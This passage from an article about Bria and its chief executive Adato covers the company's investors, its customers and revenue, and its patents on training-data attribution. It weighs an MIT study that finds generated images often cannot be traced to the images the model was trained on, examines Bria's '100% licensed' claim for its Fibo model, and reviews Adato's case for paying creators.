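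It is not known whether Publicis was a customer of Bria as well as an investor. The Series A announcement lists it only as an investor, but advertising agencies are among Bria's intended buyers, so the group might have invested in a tool that it already used or wanted to influence. Depositphotos is not known to have invested in Bria, but it supplies pictures to the company and in April 2024 launched a generator built with Bria's technology, according to a news item on Bria's blog.

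Investments from those without such ties are more informative about the business. Entrée, GFT, Intel and IN Venture invested again in 2025, when they presumably knew the company's accounts, but they had existing stakes to protect. Red Dot had no existing stake, so its decision to lead the Series B is the strongest sign of confidence among the announcements.

### Customers, revenue and payments

None of the funding releases includes revenue or profit figures. In March 2025, Adato told TechCrunch that Bria had 40 customers and that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, had grown by more than 400% in the previous year. That means it more than quintupled, but he gave no starting figure, so the amount can't be calculated from the growth rate.

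NVIDIA had already said in March 2024 that Bria had "dozens" of business clients. If that meant at least 24, the number of customers grew by at most two-thirds in the following year. Most of the increase in revenue would then have come from customers paying more, unless the two counts defined customers differently.

Bria had 40 employees in March 2025, and Adato expected to double that by the end of the year. Startupim listed 86 employees in September.

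The largest remaining gap is what picture owners are paid, since much of Bria's case rests on those payments. Adato did not tell Digiday how much a creator would earn. In a demonstration for the site, a picture generated from the prompt "ocean sun" earned a reward for 621 training images. As an illustration, if a customer paid $1 for that picture and the owners' half were divided equally, each image would earn about 0.08 cents. A large agency with millions of pictures could still collect a useful sum at such rates, but a photographer with a few hundred would need an enormous number of sales.

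As of early November 2026, CTech's list of its stories about Bria included no later funding round, sale or restructuring. The newest story was an October article about AI in advertising by Michael Feinstein, by then Bria's chief technology officer. The list has only five stories and omits the Bright Pixel investment, so it could also omit a small deal, though it would probably include a sale of the whole company.

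## Attribution patents and his work as chief executive

To pay picture owners by contribution, Bria has to estimate each owner's contribution, and Adato co-invented its patented methods for doing this. Two of the patents were granted in 2024. US 11,947,922, granted in April, starts from the prompt, the text a user types to request a picture. US 12,033,372, granted in July, starts from the finished picture. Patent Leaderboard's *Dvir Yerushalmi*, a list of one co-inventor's patents, names Michael Feinstein, Efrat Taig and Ori Liberman as other co-inventors of the first, and Ran Achituv and Eyal Gutflaish as other co-inventors of the second.

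### From a generated picture to a payment

In November 2024 Bria received another patent with the same title and inventors as the July one. Its abstract, by Adato, Achituv and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing generated visual content to training examples* (US 12,142,029), outlines the method:

1. The software receives a picture that a generative model has made.
2. It determines the picture's properties.
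3. It determines the properties of each training picture.
4. It uses both sets of properties to attribute the new picture to a subgroup of the training pictures.
5. It updates a record for the source of that subgroup, which could be a photographer's or an agency's account.

Bria's *Attribution Technology* describes how the company applies this. Bria converts every training picture into vectors (lists of numbers) and stores them in a database. When a model makes a picture, the software searches the database for training pictures with similar composition, style, objects, texture, background or foreground. It then gives each match a relative weight in less than 50 milliseconds. Bria says that works scoring above a relevance threshold earn continuing payments.

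For customers who run the models on their own computers, Bria supplies a small program that runs beside the model and keeps a log for calculating payments. If the computer has no internet connection, the customer periodically uploads the log in encrypted batches.

This example is invented, including the rule that turns scores into shares. A customer pays $2 for a picture of a lighthouse, so the owners' half is $1. The threshold is 0.4, and three training pictures pass it, Anna's with a score of 0.9, Ben's with 0.6 and Carla's with 0.5. The scores add up to 2.0, so Anna receives 45 cents, Ben 30 and Carla 25. If Bria raised the threshold to 0.55, Carla would receive nothing, and Anna and Ben would get 60 and 40 cents for the same picture.

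A granted patent means an examiner accepted the method as new and adequately described. The examiner does not check whether the shares reflect real influence or whether the owners receive fair pay.

As with Trax's patents, a grant doesn't show that the company uses the method. The April patent covers attribution "based on the prompt used to generate the media", according to Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *Patent Issued for Prompt-based attribution of generated media contents to training examples* (2024). Given the prompt "lighthouse at dusk", for example, such a program might credit pictures whose captions contain those words. But a short prompt leaves out most of what ends up in the picture, and Bria now advertises attribution "from output, not prompt". It still obtained another prompt-based patent in May 2025, according to Trea.

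Adato and his co-inventors applied for the November patent on 14 November 2022, about three weeks after Bria's public launch and before Getty sued Stability AI. Bria was therefore working on attribution before that lawsuit made it more valuable. The oldest Bria applications on Trea's list, published in May 2022, cover looped video clips, image editing from text and similar tools. This suggests that the editing work came before attribution, although Adato told Pulse 2.0 that Bria solved attribution first.

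### Resemblance and influence

Bria's method assumes that training pictures resembling an output helped to produce it. The main technical objection is that this may be false. The best evidence comes from *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, by Dai and Gifford (2026), two computer scientists at MIT. They tested influence by removal, on the reasoning that a training image is not responsible for a picture if the model would have made the same picture without it.

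Retraining a model once for every image would take far too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built models from several smaller networks and averaged their predictions. Suppose each training image goes to a different pair of four networks. Switching off one pair removes all influence of the image assigned to that pair, while every other image has still reached at least one of the two remaining networks. The reduced model then generates the picture again from the same random noise.

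They did this with 24 models trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, and measured the largest change that any single removal caused. The change shrank as the training set grew, including when they removed all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. To check that their unusual design had not caused the effect, they trained 1,282 small models in the ordinary way and found the same trend.

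They also tested resemblance directly by crediting each generated picture to the most similar training image and then removing that image's source. With 1,336 artworks in the training set, the closest match to one generated picture was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting possibly by Robert Campin. Removing all of Campin's work changed the result considerably. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the result largely unchanged. False attributions became more common as training sets grew. On models trained on tens of thousands of images, the nearest match is "almost never the actual cause", according to the trade site Kaptur. Bria trained its recent models on 479 million images, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), nearly 3,000 times as many as the largest model in the study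 used.

The study did not test Bria's software, which compares several properties and divides the credit among many pictures. Removing one image at a time can also miss the influence that similar images have together. If Anna's and Ben's lighthouses are almost identical, removing either one may change nothing, because the model can still learn from the other. The test would then find no influence for either, even if removing both would change the picture. Dai and Gifford suspect that this sort of redundancy explains their result, and they limit their conclusion to single images, people and artists.

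Bria could therefore defend its method better if it paid large groups. To some extent it does, since most of its licensors are agencies and Bria describes the technology as measuring each licensor's contribution. Grouping may not be enough, though. In one experiment, Dai and Gifford divided images of handwritten digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, and a group's influence still fell as the training set grew. But Bria has fewer than 96 suppliers, and an agency with an unusual collection would have more influence than a random group. The objection also applies fully again if an agency tries to divide its income among photographers by influence.

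Bria gives a speed for its attribution software but no error rate. It also promises that identical outputs always produce identical attributions, which would make the software consistent but not necessarily accurate. Spotify can count plays, but Bria has to estimate what it pays for. Owners could still agree by contract to divide the money by resemblance, without claiming to know what caused an output. But Bria claims to measure influence, so it needs evidence of the kind Dai and Gifford looked for.

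Other researchers are trying to avoid the problem by marking the training material in advance. Adobe Research's *TokenTrace at CVPR 2026* describes a method that attaches watermarks to visual concepts during training and looks for traces of them in the output. Adobe competes with Bria, so it has its own reasons to promote a different approach. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the law professor James Grimmelmann says courts will need other ways to judge whether a model has copied something.

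### How many patents he has

Adato told Pulse 2.0 that he had been granted more than 50 patents. Patent Leaderboard counts 43 US grants, including 27 that belong to Trax and 14 that belong to Bria. Patents in other countries could make up the difference, or he may have counted applications as well as grants. Trea lists his 30 latest applications separately, but many have the same titles as his grants, so adding the two lists would count some work twice.

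Even the 43 grants cover fewer than 43 separate inventions. For example, two grants for a shelf-mounted camera share a title, as do two for attributing generated pictures. Six of Bria's 14 grants mention attribution in their titles.

### Fibo and the limits of "100% licensed"

Bria's main new model in this period was Fibo, which it released in the European Union in late October 2025. Fibo Lite followed in December and Fibo Edit in January 2026. Fibo generates images from a long description with separate entries for details such as lighting, composition and camera settings, so a user who wants softer light can change only the lighting entry. With most image generators, the user has to rewrite the prompt and may get a completely different picture. In Bria's online service, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the long description from the user's request, according to Bria's documentation.

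Adato told Pulse 2.0 that everything Bria offers is built on "100% licensed data". The training summary, which the EU's AI Act requires, supports a narrower claim. Bria states that it trained Fibo only on licensed pictures and did no web scraping. But Fibo also contains two components from other companies:

- SmolLM3-3B, from Hugging Face, turns the description into numbers that the image model can use. Its developers trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), including text from the web.
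- A component of Alibaba's Wan2.2 compresses images into a smaller form and turns the model's output back into pixels. Alibaba has not published a summary of its training data.

Bria makes no promise about where the data for either component came from. Its usual checks rely on warranties from licensors, which open-source licences normally exclude. To its credit, Bria disclosed the components voluntarily, but "100% licensed" describes only the part it trained itself. Anyone whose pictures helped to train Alibaba's component gets nothing from Bria's scheme. The summary is Bria's own account, not an outside audit.

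The figure of 479 million images is less than half the billion that Bria has advertised since 2024. Both figures may be correct if Bria holds licences for many images it did not use.

Bria also offers illustrators Bria Create, a tool for training a model on their own work. Bria's *From skeptic to founding artist* follows Asaf Hanuka, who uploaded drawings and had to rewrite the software's description because it covered the people in the drawings instead of the style. With Bria Create, the source of the style is known from the start, so nobody has to infer it from resemblance.

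### Hollywood and the awards

Adato was still chief executive in 2026, when Bria won two awards at the Hollywood Professional Association's Tech Retreat, a meeting on media technology. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli company Bria wins top Hollywood tech awards for ethical generative AI*, they were the Transformative Impact Award and the Innovation in Pre-Production Award. Leon Silverman, the association's former president, described the first as an award for the technology with the most potential to transform the industry, so it is not evidence that the attribution is accurate. Ynetnews also reports that Fast Company included Bria in its 2025 "Next Big Thing in AI" list.

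A campaign for the supermarket chain Lidl won a Gold at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. Adato told Pulse 2.0 that Bria had worked on it with Publicis and its agency Marcel. So Publicis has used Bria's technology for a client as well as investing in the company.

After the Hollywood awards, Bria announced a plan for an image, video, music and text model that film studios would jointly own and govern. The studios would train it on their own libraries, and Bria would supply the infrastructure and the attribution. Ynetnews does not name any participating studio. Attribution might work better here than among thousands of photographers, because the training data would come from only a few owners with large and distinctive collections.

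Adato has a related idea called "Premium IP", in which owners would charge different prices for different uses of their characters. In his hypothetical example, Marvel could license Spider-Man for $50 to a social media marketer, $500 to a merchandise designer and $5,000 to a film production team. Bria's general models exclude copyrighted characters, so the scheme would need separately licensed material.

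### His case for payment and control

Adato told Ynetnews that the people whose work trains AI models deserve payment. He told Pulse 2.0 that generative AI would become either the next Napster, the music-sharing service that record companies sued, or the next Spotify. He believes Spotify succeeded because it built licences and payments into its service, not because it was ethical.

This view suits Bria's business. If courts or governments made every developer pay for training pictures, Bria's competitors would face costs that Bria already bears. His case would be stronger with support from people who don't sell licensed models.

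His other main argument is that businesses need to control AI and know where its output comes from. He traces this view to Trax, where he learned that AI succeeds only if it fits a company's infrastructure and rules. Companies with confidential designs have good reasons to keep a model on their own computers, and Bria sells that option.

Adato overstated the engine's legal effect when he told Pulse 2.0 that Bria's attribution engine helps to make generated content "copyrightable". Copyright in the United States requires a human author, and licensing the training pictures doesn't meet that requirement. His phrase "legally bulletproof" is also too strong for models that include components whose training data Bria can't vouch for.

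Adato argues that creators should be paid, but Bria pays its licensors, which are mostly agencies. What a photographer receives therefore depends largely on the photographer's contract with the agency.
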